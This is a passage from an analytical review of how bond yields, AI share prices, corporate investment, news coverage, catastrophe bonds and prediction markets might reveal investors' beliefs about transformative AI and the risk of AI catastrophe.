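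The next step is to plot the changes in forward rates around releases, minus the average change around all dates, against h. The slope is almost zero and entirely ordinary compared with the placebo lists, so in this model a change in uncertainty explains very little. The level is −0.098 percentage points, lower than in nearly 99% of the placebo lists. This gives one equation with two unknowns:

change in δ + γ × change in g = −0.098 points

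If beliefs about extreme outcomes did not change and γ is 2, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. If growth expectations did not change, it lowered the annual probability of extinction or post-scarcity by 0.098 points. Investors might also have changed both beliefs, for example by raising expected growth by 0.05 points and lowering the probability of an extreme outcome by 0.198 points.

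The totals are hard to believe. The second reading implies that the expected annual hazard fell by 2.93 percentage points over 30 releases. A hazard can't fall below zero, so investors in late 2022 would have needed to expect an annual hazard of at least 2.93% from about 2032 onwards. Thirty years at that rate would give a 58% chance of extinction or post-scarcity. The first reading implies that expected growth fell by 1.47 points, which is most of the 2% that economists usually assume for a rich country. Investors may have revised their beliefs in the opposite direction between releases. Andrews and Farboodi also find the magnitudes surprisingly large, and consider several explanations that involve neither lower expected growth nor a lower hazard.

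### Saving by the wealthy and safer government debt

Two of these explanations depend on who receives the gains from AI. In Maresca's second model, the people whose trading sets bond yields may lose income while shareholders get richer. Wealthy households save a larger share of their income, so in Ricardo Caballero's argument, as Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, an AI boom that mostly enriches them raises total saving and lowers interest rates. The low rates then help keep share prices and investment in AI high. Everybody's consumption can rise in Caballero's account, whereas Maresca's mechanism requires some people to expect to consume less.

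Both explanations are consistent with yields falling most when general AI seemed closer. Andrews and Farboodi did not test either directly, for instance by checking whether wealthy households bought more bonds after a release.

Lustig, Kung and Paron offer a different explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Future budget surpluses back government debt, and faster growth increases tax revenue much more than it increases spending. According to the Congressional Budget Office, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. If AI makes growth faster, the budget balance improves, government bonds become safer, and investors accept a lower yield.

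Lustig, Kung and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of a debt now worth $32 trillion, and could lower yields by 70 basis points. They report that the 10-year yield fell by an average of 9 basis points over fifteen days for an earlier list of 17 releases. By their figures, a rise in expected annual growth of 0.013 percentage points would be enough to explain that fall. This is an advantage over the previous calculation, which needed large changes in beliefs and had growth expectations moving in the wrong direction.

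However, the figures are shaky. The same post also gives the effect on yields as 101 basis points instead of 70, and gives two values for how strongly revenue responds to growth. The projected surpluses for the next 30 years are negative overall, so the entire value of the debt depends on what happens after 2055. Congress might also spend the gains, as it did when it cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

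If investors had become less worried about the American government defaulting, the price of insurance against a default should have fallen. Andrews and Farboodi find no clear pattern in the price of five-year insurance, although five-year Treasury yields fell. Safer government debt should also widen the gap between corporate and Treasury yields, unless companies became safer too. The gap widened around the 13 slower releases but not the 17 faster ones, which may simply mean that investors became more worried about companies that depend on AI around the slower releases.

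These facts count against the fiscal explanation, but not decisively. A government that borrows in its own currency can reduce its debts through inflation without defaulting, and default insurance does not cover that. The rise in the Treasury-to-TIPS ratio is consistent with investors fearing such inflation less. But TIPS already protect against inflation, so the fall in their yields needs another explanation, such as a smaller premium for holding long-term bonds.

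### Open and closed models

Almost all the models on Andrews and Farboodi's lists are closed, meaning the company keeps the trained model on its own computers and charges for access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, and covers 23 open and 24 closed models released between late 2022 and 2025.

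| Change by 15 trading days after release | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year Treasury yield | down 13–18 basis points | up 11–15 |
| 30-year TIPS yield | down 7–10 | up 7–9 |

The change in Treasury yields differs by 27 to 30 basis points between open and closed releases (p < 0.01). The rise after open releases is less certain than the fall after closed ones, and in some tests it is hard to distinguish from the ordinary trend. Across all 47 models, the average effect is close to zero. If this wider list is the right one to use, the implausible totals disappear, because AI releases as a whole did not push yields down.

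Björkegren also split the releases by the model's quality, its distance from the best model available, and the change in Metaculus forecasts, and split the open models by whether a Chinese laboratory made them. None of these splits made a meaningful difference. Finding no difference by forecast change appears to contradict Andrews and Farboodi, but pooling open and closed models could hide the pattern they found. Among closed models alone, his estimates suggest larger falls in yields when general AI seemed closer, though these estimates are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek to their list, yields still fell around the faster releases, but the result was less statistically significant.

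Open and closed models use similar technology, so technical progress alone can't easily explain why yields moved in opposite directions around their releases. The difference favours explanations based on who benefits. A closed model may enrich the shareholders of a few companies, who save much of the gain, while an open one lets many firms borrow and invest to build their own systems. The fiscal explanation fits less well, because growth from open models would also produce tax revenue.

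Fear of extinction could also explain the changes in yields. Some commentators consider open-weight models especially dangerous because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall them. If investors agree, an open release would raise the perceived risk of extinction, and yields with it. The explanation also requires closed releases to lower that risk, perhaps by keeping the most capable systems under one company's control. Bond prices alone are weak evidence for both assumptions.

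A simpler possibility is that the result is due to chance. Björkegren tried several ways of dividing the same releases, and the division into open and closed gave the strongest result. He warns that the dates of open and closed releases might also be related to market movements for reasons unconnected with AI.

### How the conclusions changed

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) concluded in *Pricing Transformative AI*, the first version of their paper, that model releases had led investors to expect lower growth, a lower risk of extinction, or both. They suggested that recent models might have made investors more pessimistic. The September 2025 version kept the basic interpretation but added evidence that forecasters had not been disappointed. Around the 2023 and 2024 releases, Metaculus users forecast an earlier date for a weaker form of general AI, though their date for full general AI did not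 clearly change.

By July 2026, the authors had stopped choosing between lower expected growth and other explanations for the falls in yields. They wrote that the data can't settle the matter and that the falls are also compatible with *higher* expected growth. They still concluded that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

| | July 2025 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
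| Release dates in main sample | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Laboratories | Five, including DeepSeek | Five, including DeepSeek | Four, without DeepSeek |
| Main measure | Mean change | Median change | Regression |
| Change in δ + γg per release | −0.132 points | −0.208 points | −0.098 points |

The first estimate of the change in beliefs was mistakenly based on a longer sample that ran into 2025. The correct figure for the 15 releases was −0.208, and the latest estimate is less than half that size.

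Some release dates also changed between versions. The 2025 versions date xAI's Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024, while the 2026 version uses 15 May. For OpenAI's o1, the 2025 versions use the full release in December 2024, and the 2026 version uses the September preview. Both choices are defensible, and yields fell in every version. But the p-values are calculated as if the list of dates was fixed in advance, and with so few events, a different list can change them considerably. Releases after December 2025 would provide a cleaner test if researchers chose the laboratories, window and dating rule before looking at the yields.

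## AI share prices and AI-risk news

Bond yields respond to everything that affects an economy, not just AI. Shares in the companies that build and supply AI are more directly tied to it, and investors have been paying high prices for them. The obvious explanation is that investors expect large profits, but they might also fear AI and be buying the shares as insurance against it.

### AI shares as insurance

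Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models the second motive. A household lives on its wages and on shares that anyone can buy. It cannot buy private AI capital, such as founders' stakes, which other people own. Each year there is a probability p of a singularity, defined as a sudden jump in AI productivity. In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by half but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less than before (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). This is not a disaster by the economists' definition, because the country as a whole gets richer.

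AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the singularity and 32% after it. Total dividends also grow by half, so AI companies' dividends become 3.2 times as large and other companies' 1.2 times as large. With risk aversion γ at 4, a dollar matters 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2 times, as much to the poorer household. So for every dollar of dividends today, an AI share would pay the equivalent of about ten dollars after the singularity, and any other share about four. The household pays extra for AI shares because their dividends are largest when it is poor.

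The table shows the price of each kind of share, as a multiple of its yearly dividend, if the singularity never kills anyone.

| Chance of a singularity per year | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.8% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |

Fear explains only part of the gap, because a household that expected to stay just as rich would still pay more for dividends that might triple. If we solve Chen's equations with γ at 2 instead of 4, the ratio at a 1% probability falls only from 2.0 to about 1.8, partly because less risk-averse investors in this model also value distant dividends more.

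AI agents generated the paper, apart from its preface and an appendix about how they worked. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, gave them an outline and a set of tests, and corrected a few errors by hand. His preface lists known flaws. One proposition, about when households would want to block AI development, is false as written. The agents also overlooked closely related research, including Andrews and Farboodi's, and they set consumption after extinction to zero when it would be cleaner to leave it undefined. None of this affects the table, and the two prices for a 1% probability do follow from the model's equations. (The paper also prints a shorter, approximate formula, which gives 76 instead of 26.5 because it assumes that every later singularity would triple AI dividends again.)

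### Why a higher chance of extinction narrows the gap

Chen also allows for a chance that the singularity kills everyone. If it does, AI shares and other shares are equally worthless, so the larger AI dividends matter only if people survive. The more likely extinction is, the less the household will pay for AI shares as insurance, and the closer their price will be to that of other shares.

An observed gap therefore fits several combinations of probabilities. These three all give a ratio of 1.7:

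| Chance of a singularity per year | Chance that it kills everyone | Price of AI shares | Price of other shares | Extinction hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 0 |
| 0.8% | 5% | 20.2 | 12.1 | 0.04% |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 0.2% |

Over 30 years, the risks in the last column add up to a 0%, 1.2% or 5.8% chance of extinction. In principle, price levels could distinguish the first row from the last, but the two prices differ by only about 3%, and AI shares can move that much in a day.

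Nobody has measured the gap well either. The paper's evidence is that the NASDAQ index, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. This is a poor measure because many NASDAQ companies have little to do with AI, the S&P 500 includes the largest AI companies, and part of the difference comes from faster growth in earnings. Expected government policy could also change the gap. If investors thought the state would tax the winners and compensate everyone else, they would need less of the insurance that AI shares provide, so those shares would be cheaper at the same p.

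The model fails for more extreme events. If a singularity multiplied output by ten but halved the household's consumption, a 0.5% annual chance of it would make the price of AI shares infinite in the model. Actual prices are finite, which is a better reason to distrust the model at such extremes than to rule out the event.

### Optimism as the rival explanation

If AI shares were mainly insurance, investors would accept a low average return on them. Babina (2025) reports in slides that companies that invest in AI carry more market risk than others, and investors normally want a higher return for that risk. The extra risk shows up mostly on days when the market rises and when there is news about AI. This looks more like a bet on growth than disaster insurance, but it does not refute Chen, because the whole market also rises in his singularity. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether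 ordinary investors get poorer when AI shares jump, which share prices do not show.

AI share prices may be high even if investors do not fear AI catastrophe and their forecasts are inaccurate. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes an economy in which temporary optimism raises share prices, which encourages investment. If the optimism lasts until companies have installed enough capital, the economy keeps a higher level of capital even after share prices fall. If it ends too early, the economy returns to where it started.

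### What companies' investment implies

Jessica Wachter, whose disaster model appeared earlier, has since applied similar methods to AI booms. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. This spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026 and about $1,090 billion in 2027. They ask how much more productive AI must have become for this spending to make sense.

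About a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year. If the $155 billion in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, the companies owned about $620 billion of it. In the model, the amount of equipment a company wants is proportional to productivity. Suppose productivity was multiplied by X before 2024. The companies would expand their equipment to X times the old amount, then replace a quarter of it in each of the next three years. As a multiple of the original $620 billion, their total spending from 2024 to 2027 would be:

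(X − 0.75) + 0.75X = 2,452 / 620

This gives an X of about 2.7. Calculated separately for each company, X ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

Wachter and Wachter estimate the probability of further booms after 2030 from share prices. In May 2026 the S&P 500 cost about 94 times its yearly dividends, more than three times the highest figure in Chen's table. If investors want a real return of 8% and receive about 1% in dividends, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. Each boom would raise dividends by 169%, so a 4% annual chance of a boom would produce that expected growth. This assumes that all the growth comes from AI booms. If dividends would grow by 2% a year without them, the same calculation gives an annual chance of about 3%.

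These figures reflect what managers and investors believe. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter call the productivity estimate an upper bound if managers are too optimistic. They also compare the spending with that on fibre-optic networks, which companies overbuilt in the late 1990s. Five companies may also be building for the same customers, each hoping to win most of them.

The 4% is separate from the model's disaster risk, which is a 3.6% annual chance of a 15% fall in consumption. Wachter and Wachter took that figure from earlier research on wars and depressions, and AI spending does not affect it.

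A possible boom can also raise the equity premium, just as a possible disaster can. Shares would pay most in a boom, when people are rich and value an extra dollar least, so investors want a higher return for holding them. With risk aversion (γ) at 3, the premium rises by about 3.1 percentage points if AI eventually becomes the whole economy. An economist who applied Barro's formula to that rise would wrongly conclude that the annual chance of losing 40% of consumption had gone up by about two percentage points.

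Investment is a poor indicator of extinction risk, even if managers worry about it. In this model, companies require a 15% return and equipment loses 25% of its value each year, so equipment must earn about 40% of its cost annually. A 1% annual chance that everyone dies raises that figure to about 41% and reduces the amount of equipment companies want by roughly 4%. That reduction would be very hard to detect during a buildout that nearly triples the amount of equipment.

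### AI-risk news and share returns

Newspapers can report a danger that companies ignore. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched the *Wall Street Journal* from 2016 to 2025 for articles containing at least one AI term and at least one word such as "risk", "threat" or "crisis". Shen found 7,787 articles, and their share of the newspaper rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025.

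Some of that rise must come from the growth in AI coverage overall, because an article about chip sales that mentions an unrelated crisis also counts. To reduce this problem, Shen used a statistical program to sort the articles' vocabulary into 18 topics, then checked the 20 most typical articles for each. Shen kept the 14 topics in which at least five of those articles actually discussed harm from AI.

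Shen then linked these topics to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which divides AI risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Shen used a language model to turn each topic's 50 most typical words and each subdomain's definition into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Shen measured how similar each topic was to each subdomain, compared the result with what randomly chosen words would give, and kept only the strongest matches for each topic, giving the rest a weight of zero.

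Four domains received some weight: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Discrimination, human–computer interaction, and AI system safety and failures received none from any topic, although the last is the domain closest to a catastrophe caused by AI systems themselves. The *Journal* did cover that subject, and one of Shen's examples is a headline about a "godfather of AI" who fears human extinction. But a rare subject can disappear in a topic because each topic is a broad mixture of words. One of the 14, for example, combines data centres with drugs and patients.

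Shen then tested whether shares that respond more strongly to a domain's news earn higher returns. For each share, Shen used a regression over three months to estimate how the price moves when there is more of this news than expected. Shen sorted the shares into five groups by this sensitivity and compared the groups' returns in the following month.

Only misinformation produced a consistent result. After adjusting for known influences on returns, the most sensitive group earned 0.49–0.57 percentage points a month more than the least sensitive. Without the adjustment, the difference was 0.43 points and not statistically significant. A second method, which estimates the reward for all four sensitivities together, found a positive reward for misinformation in all 30 versions of the test, but not for any of the other three domains.

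However, the label "misinformation" is misleading, because the whole factor comes from a single topic about elections, regulation and online platforms. The topic contributes 36% of its weight to the factor, so an article devoted half to that topic adds 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 to the day's total, whether or not it mentions false information. The factor peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and the White House's executive order on AI, so Shen interprets a rise as news that AI policy is becoming clearer. Shares that do well on such news do badly when policy is uncertain, and investors want a higher return for that risk.

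The direction of the result supports this interpretation over one based on fear. If the factor measured danger, shares that rose with it would act as insurance, like AI shares in Chen's model, and should earn less than others. But Shen arrived at the explanation after seeing the result. The gap in sensitivity between the top and bottom groups also shrinks by about 95% in the month after sorting, so the groups may differ mostly by chance. The study had no measure of AI system failures, so it cannot show that investors ignore them.

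### Shocks to the AI industry

In *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, Campos-Martins (2024) looks for days when many AI companies' shares made unusually large moves together. Her data cover 15 American companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM, from March 2004 to March 2024.

She first removes the part of each share's return explained by the market and the average AI share. She then divides the rest by the volatility expected for that share on that day and squares the result, so that an ordinary surprise scores about 1. High scores at many companies indicate a common shock. To exclude events such as the pandemic, she estimates the shocks that hit every sector, removes them and repeats the calculation for the AI companies.

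The largest AI shocks occurred on 22 April 2016, 24 July 2020 and 12 July 2018. Campos-Martins links the shocks to acquisitions, product releases and regulation, such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in July 2020 and the launch of a European AI alliance in July 2018. She admits that it is hard to find matching events for many of the dates.

Company results often explain the shocks better. On 24 July 2020, Intel's shares fell by about 16% after it announced a delay to its next-generation chips, and shares in its rival AMD rose by about as much. She links a shock on 10 February 2011 to the victory of IBM's Watson computer on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but the broadcasts began four days later. Cisco's shares fell 14% on 10 February after disappointing results. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 does not appear among the 20 largest shocks.

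Because the index uses squared returns, it also cannot distinguish good news from bad. The average AI share rose on nine of the 20 days with the largest shocks. Tesla and Salesforce shares do not respond to the index at all, which Campos-Martins calls surprising, and Nvidia shares hardly do. The index is best used as a history of volatility among large technology companies.

### Testing share prices on AI incidents

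Security incidents provide a more direct test because they may change investors' views of how dangerous AI is. Neither study covers the AI security incidents of July to September 2026, which a later section describes, because Shen's data end in December 2025 and Campos-Martins's in March 2024.

Researchers studying those incidents would have to date each one by when investors learned of it, which may be weeks after it happened. If the company responsible is privately owned, it has no traded share price, so they would have to use the share prices of its suppliers, investors and competitors. The results would also be noisy. If an AI share typically moves by 2.5% a day, the average move over three incidents is uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points, so an average fall of 2% could easily be chance.

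Even a clear reaction could mean several things. AI shares might fall because investors expect stricter regulation, or rise because the incident shows how capable the systems are. Chen's table also shows how a frightening incident could leave prices almost unchanged. Suppose investors raise their estimate of the annual chance of a singularity from 0.8% to 1%, and their estimate of the chance that it would kill everyone from zero to 20%. The price of AI shares falls from 21.2 to 20.5 times dividends, or about 3%, and other shares fall by about 2%, even though the extinction risk has risen from zero to 0.2% a year. If investors had changed only the first estimate, AI shares would have risen by 25%.

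Finer's comparison of companies inside and outside the largest cities in 1962 suggests a better design. Researchers could choose in advance the companies, such as insurers that cover cyberattacks, that would lose most from a particular kind of AI failure, and compare them with similar companies that would lose little.

### From these series to a probability

| Series | What it measures | What is missing |
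|---|---|---|
| Price gap between AI shares and others | Willingness to pay for exposure to AI | How much of it is fear, and how often the feared event ends in catastrophe |
| AI investment | Hopes of growth | The chance that growth comes with a catastrophe |
| AI-risk articles | Attention | The change in hazard for each extra article |
| Common shocks to AI companies | Turbulence in the industry | The direction and cause of each shock |

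The price gap comes closest to a probability, because Chen's model already contains one. Suppose AI shares cost 1.7 times as much as others, relative to dividends, and we want the annual hazard of extinction. We would need to take these steps:

1. Remove ordinary growth. If faster growth alone would justify a ratio of 1.4, a ratio of about 1.2 remains to be explained. In Chen's table, that lowers the annual chance of a singularity from 0.8% to about 0.3%.
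2. Decide how much the household would lose and how much it dislikes the loss. If it lost half its consumption instead of a quarter, a dollar would matter 16 times as much to it instead of 3.2, and a much smaller probability would explain the same gap.
3. Multiply by the chance that a singularity kills everyone. At 5%, the extinction hazard is 0.015% a year, and at 20% it is 0.06%.
4. Compare the result with something independent, such as dated forecasts.

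The chance of an AI boom inferred from investment figures also has to be multiplied by the chance that a boom ends in catastrophe. If the annual chance of a boom is 4% and one boom in a hundred ends in catastrophe, the hazard is 0.04% a year. If one in ten does, it is 0.4%. Companies' spending is evidence only about the chance of a boom.

News coverage can't be converted into a probability of AI catastrophe without knowing the slope, which is how much the hazard rises with each extra article. Manela and Moreira could estimate their slope from three disasters, but there have been no AI disasters to use. If the hazard were proportional to the share of articles about AI risk, it would have risen 25-fold between 2016 and 2025, but that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 0.25% a year or from 0.1% to 2.5%. A researcher could instead fit the slope to forecasters' estimates, but then the level of the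 hazard would come from the forecasters, and the articles would show only when it changed. The industry shocks are even harder to convert into a probability, because someone would first have to decide which of them were bad news about the safety of AI.

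## Catastrophe bonds, prediction markets and forecasts of AI disaster

A share price reflects both fear of AI and hopes of profit. The price of a contract that pays out only after a specified disaster is easier to interpret, and a large market in such contracts already exists for hurricanes and earthquakes. An insurer that wants protection against a severe hurricane can issue a catastrophe bond. Investors put up, say, $100 million, which a separate company holds in safe assets. Each year the insurer pays them a premium, called the spread, on top of the interest from those assets. If a hurricane meets the conditions in the contract, the insurer takes some or all of the $100 million. Otherwise the investors get their money back when the bond matures, usually after a few years.

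### From a spread to a probability

A bond's expected loss is the share of their money that investors should lose in an average year. They want a spread larger than this, and traders call the spread divided by the expected loss the multiple. Therefore:

annual probability of the event = spread / (multiple × share of the money lost)

At a multiple of three, a 6% spread implies an expected loss of 2% a year. The event's annual probability is then 2% if it would wipe out the whole bond, or 4% if it would wipe out only half.

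The insurer AXA XL issued a bond in 2026 that comes close to this example. According to Artemis' *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond*, it covers American storms and terrorism and pays a 6% spread, which is 2.8 times its expected loss of 2.16%. Two modelling firms produced the expected loss figure, one for storms and one for terrorism. Investors in such a bond start with a modelled probability and agree on a price. There is no accepted model for AI catastrophe, so an observer would have to infer the probability from the price, using a multiple borrowed from other kinds of bond.

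The multiple also changes. The table uses average multiples for new bonds from Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026).

| Second quarter of | Average multiple | Expected loss implied by a 6% spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.82 | 1.2% |
| 2025 | 3.14 | 1.9% |
| 2026 | 2.29 | 2.6% |

The implied risk more than doubles in three years although the spread stays the same. Multiples fell largely because more investors wanted these bonds. Multiples are higher for rarer events, and some bonds with an expected loss below 1% still had multiples above ten in 2026. A spread of 1.3% implies an expected loss of 0.57% at the average multiple but only 0.13% at a multiple of ten. Using the average multiple therefore overstates the probability of the rarest events.

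### A bond on AI disaster

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that AI developers issue similar bonds to cover large-scale harm, such as an AI-run cyberattack that severely damages the power grid. (Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea.) Developers might issue the bonds voluntarily to protect themselves against lawsuits, or regulators could require a minimum amount of cover as a condition of a licence.

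Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger for paying out a catastrophe bond. The bond could pay when a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow. It could pay after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above some threshold, which is quick but hard to specify. Or it could pay when AI-related losses across the industry pass a set amount. That avoids arguments about which company was responsible, but it gives each company less reason to be careful.

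Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a payment to investors of 10–14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350–500 million of cover. The 2% is an assumption, so these figures are not evidence about the danger. Inferring the expected loss from the payment would require knowing the multiple, which Artemis defines as the payment divided by the expected loss. Reti and Weil's multiple is between five and seven. A payment of 12% would imply an expected loss of 2% at a multiple of six, but 5.2% at the spring 2026 average of about 2.3.

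The hardest part is defining the event that triggers a payout. A reader of AI Frontiers, which published the proposal, objected that it is vague about triggers and asked how anyone would decide which damage AI had caused. The AXA XL bond handles a similar problem by requiring the American government to certify an attack as terrorism. But the government never certified the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, so the terrorism part of the spread measures the chance of a certified attack, which is lower than the chance of any attack.

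Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, make a similar proposal for present-day AI and let each developer write its own trigger. They expect investors to demand a higher return if the trigger is vague, which may discourage vague triggers. But letting developers choose their triggers would make the bond prices harder to use as a signal, because the prices of bonds with different triggers reflect the chances of different events.

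Their model also shows how risk aversion affects the price. An investor puts all her money either into a safe asset that returns r per dollar or into a bond that returns R, unless a disaster with probability F wipes it out. She is indifferent between them when

1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − F)(1 − e^(−aR))

Here a measures her risk aversion, on a different scale from γ. With a safe return of 4% and a 2% chance of disaster, the bond must pay 3.8 percentage points more than the safe asset if a is 1, and 7.7 points more if a is 2. If a is 4, no return is high enough and nobody buys the bond. In this model, unsold bonds could equally mean that investors are cautious or, as Reti and Weil suggest, that the danger is greater than developers or regulators had assumed.

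Investors would have other reasons to want a high multiple. A disaster large enough to trigger the bond would probably also sink AI shares, so they would lose money on both, whereas a hurricane has little effect on the stock market. They would also have no history of losses to study. Many companies depend on the same few AI models, so one failure could hit all of them, according to research by the insurance economist Martin Eling summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*.

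The bond could also change the risk it measures, because a developer that no longer bears the full cost of a disaster has less reason to prevent one. Economists call this moral hazard. Reti and Weil would charge developers more if they did badly on an independent safety index. This might restore the incentive, but part of the payment would then reflect the index rather than investors' judgement of the danger.

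### Bonds and insurance in 2026

Nobody appears to have issued an AI catastrophe bond yet. The risks that Artemis lists for new bonds in the first half of 2026 include cyberattacks and terrorism, but not AI. Insurers are considering bonds for data centres, but Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* says these would mainly cover natural disasters that damage the buildings. Their prices would contain no information about harm from AI systems.

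Cyber bonds are the closest existing substitute. Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news* reports that in July 2026 the investment manager Man Group argued that these bonds could withstand the disruption from Anthropic's hacking-capable model Claude Mythos. The bonds count each attack separately and pay only after very large losses, so a wave of small AI-run attacks might hardly affect their prices, even if it signalled growing danger.

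The first cyber bonds paid much higher multiples than hurricane bonds with similar expected losses. That gap has since narrowed, although the rating agency AM Best says in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* that it has not disappeared. Spreads on AI bonds would probably also fall for several years as investors get used to them, and an observer could easily mistake this for a fall in the hazard.

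Some ordinary insurance for AI exists. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* report. The largest developers would like to buy billions of dollars of cover, but the head of one AI insurer says cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warns in its filing for a stock market listing that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

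Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their existing policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers refuse risks they cannot estimate as well as those they consider likely, and most of the excluded claims would concern ordinary harm such as copyright infringement or bad advice, so the exclusions do not imply a high probability of catastrophe.

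### Why prediction markets misprice remote events

On a prediction market, people can bet on a disaster without an insurer or a developer issuing anything. A Yes contract pays a dollar if the event happens and a No contract pays a dollar if it doesn't, so together they cost about a dollar. A Yes price of 3 cents doesn't necessarily mean that traders put the probability at 3%.

This conclusion is unsafe if the event is far away, because the market usually holds the stakes until the end without paying interest. At 4% interest, a dollar due in ten years is worth 68 cents today. Suppose a trader believes a disaster has a 3% chance of happening within ten years. A No contract is worth 0.97 × 68, or about 66 cents, to her, so she will bet against the disaster only if Yes costs more than about 34 cents, and on it only if Yes costs less than 2 cents. Between those prices, she keeps her money in the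 bank, and the price can drift without anyone having a reason to correct it. For a contract that ends in a year, the range shrinks to roughly 3–7 cents. It also narrows if the market pays interest on the stakes, as the American exchange Kalshi has done.

Economists have found in decades of horse-racing data that gamblers tend to overpay for long shots. Because people have little reason to bet against a remote disaster, a few enthusiasts can keep the price of betting on it too high.

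No one would be alive to collect a winning bet on extinction, so a contract that pays out if extinction happens should trade at zero. Its price can stay above zero because few people will tie up their money for years to bet against it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks that AI will probably cause human extinction, tried to avoid this problem on Manifold, where people bet with play money. Traders in his market bet on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, but the market closes at the start of 2027 and returns the stakes. Traders keep any profit or loss they made by buying and selling before then. At the beginning of 2025, the probability was 13% in his market and 5% in an ordinary Manifold market on the same event. The difference could be due to the payment rule or to Yudkowsky's followers preferring his market. His rule also rewards people for predicting what other traders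 will think in 2026, which may have little to do with what happens by 2030.

### Contracts on smaller disasters

People can collect on a bet about a disaster that kills a thousand people. The table shows probabilities from the start of 2025 on Manifold and Metaculus, where members submit forecasts instead of trading.

| Disaster | Deadline | Probability | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage (Metaculus) | Before 2032 | 80% | AI behaves unexpectedly, without human negligence |
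| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion (Metaculus) | Before 2032 | 25% | The same |
| 1,000 deaths (Manifold) | Before 2029 | 55% | AI acts maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement |
| 10,000 deaths (Manifold) | Before 2029 | 56% | The same |
| 1 million deaths or $100 billion (Manifold) | Before 2030 | 32% | Misuse by people also counts |

The two Manifold markets on deaths before 2029 contradict each other, because every disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000, so the larger toll cannot be more likely. Each market had fewer than 15 traders, so nobody had taken the easy profit from trading on the difference. A market on 100,000 deaths in the same series had 28 traders. The Manifold price for 1,000 deaths implies a hazard of about 20% a year, five times the 4% that the Metaculus forecast implies for a disaster of at least that size. Different rules may explain some of this gap, but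 the Manifold figure deserves little weight because so few people traded.

The last question covers both deaths and economic damage. A software failure could do $100 billion of damage without killing anyone, so the price could rise without traders expecting more deaths. In a similar Manifold question about $1 billion of damage, each death counts as $10 million and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count. The person who wrote the question decides whether the AI was advanced enough, so traders are also betting on that person's judgement.

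All these figures date from before the AI security incidents of summer 2026, so they can't show how traders reacted to them.

### Forecasts since 2023

Metaculus also has questions about much larger disasters. At the beginning of 2025, its members gave a 33% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period this century, and a 40% chance that AI would be the cause if one happened. Multiplying the two gives a 13% chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale. The forecast year for such an AI catastrophe had stayed between 2035 and 2037 for more than a year, so there is little sign that opinion changed during 2024.

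Other answers are hard to reconcile. Members gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, but a 7% chance that humans would go extinct within five years of the first general AI system. Different people answer each question, and few check that the answers agree.

Long-run estimates can also change solely because people revise when they expect general AI to arrive. Metaculus members put the risk of an existential catastrophe, which usually means extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, at 50% if general AI arrived between 2025 and 2030, 29% in the following decade, 12% between 2040 and 2060, and 8% after that. If forecasters give those four periods probabilities of 20%, 40%, 25% and 15%, the overall risk is 26%. If they then come to expect AI sooner and change the probabilities to 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the overall risk rises to 36%, even though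 their risk estimate for each period is unchanged.

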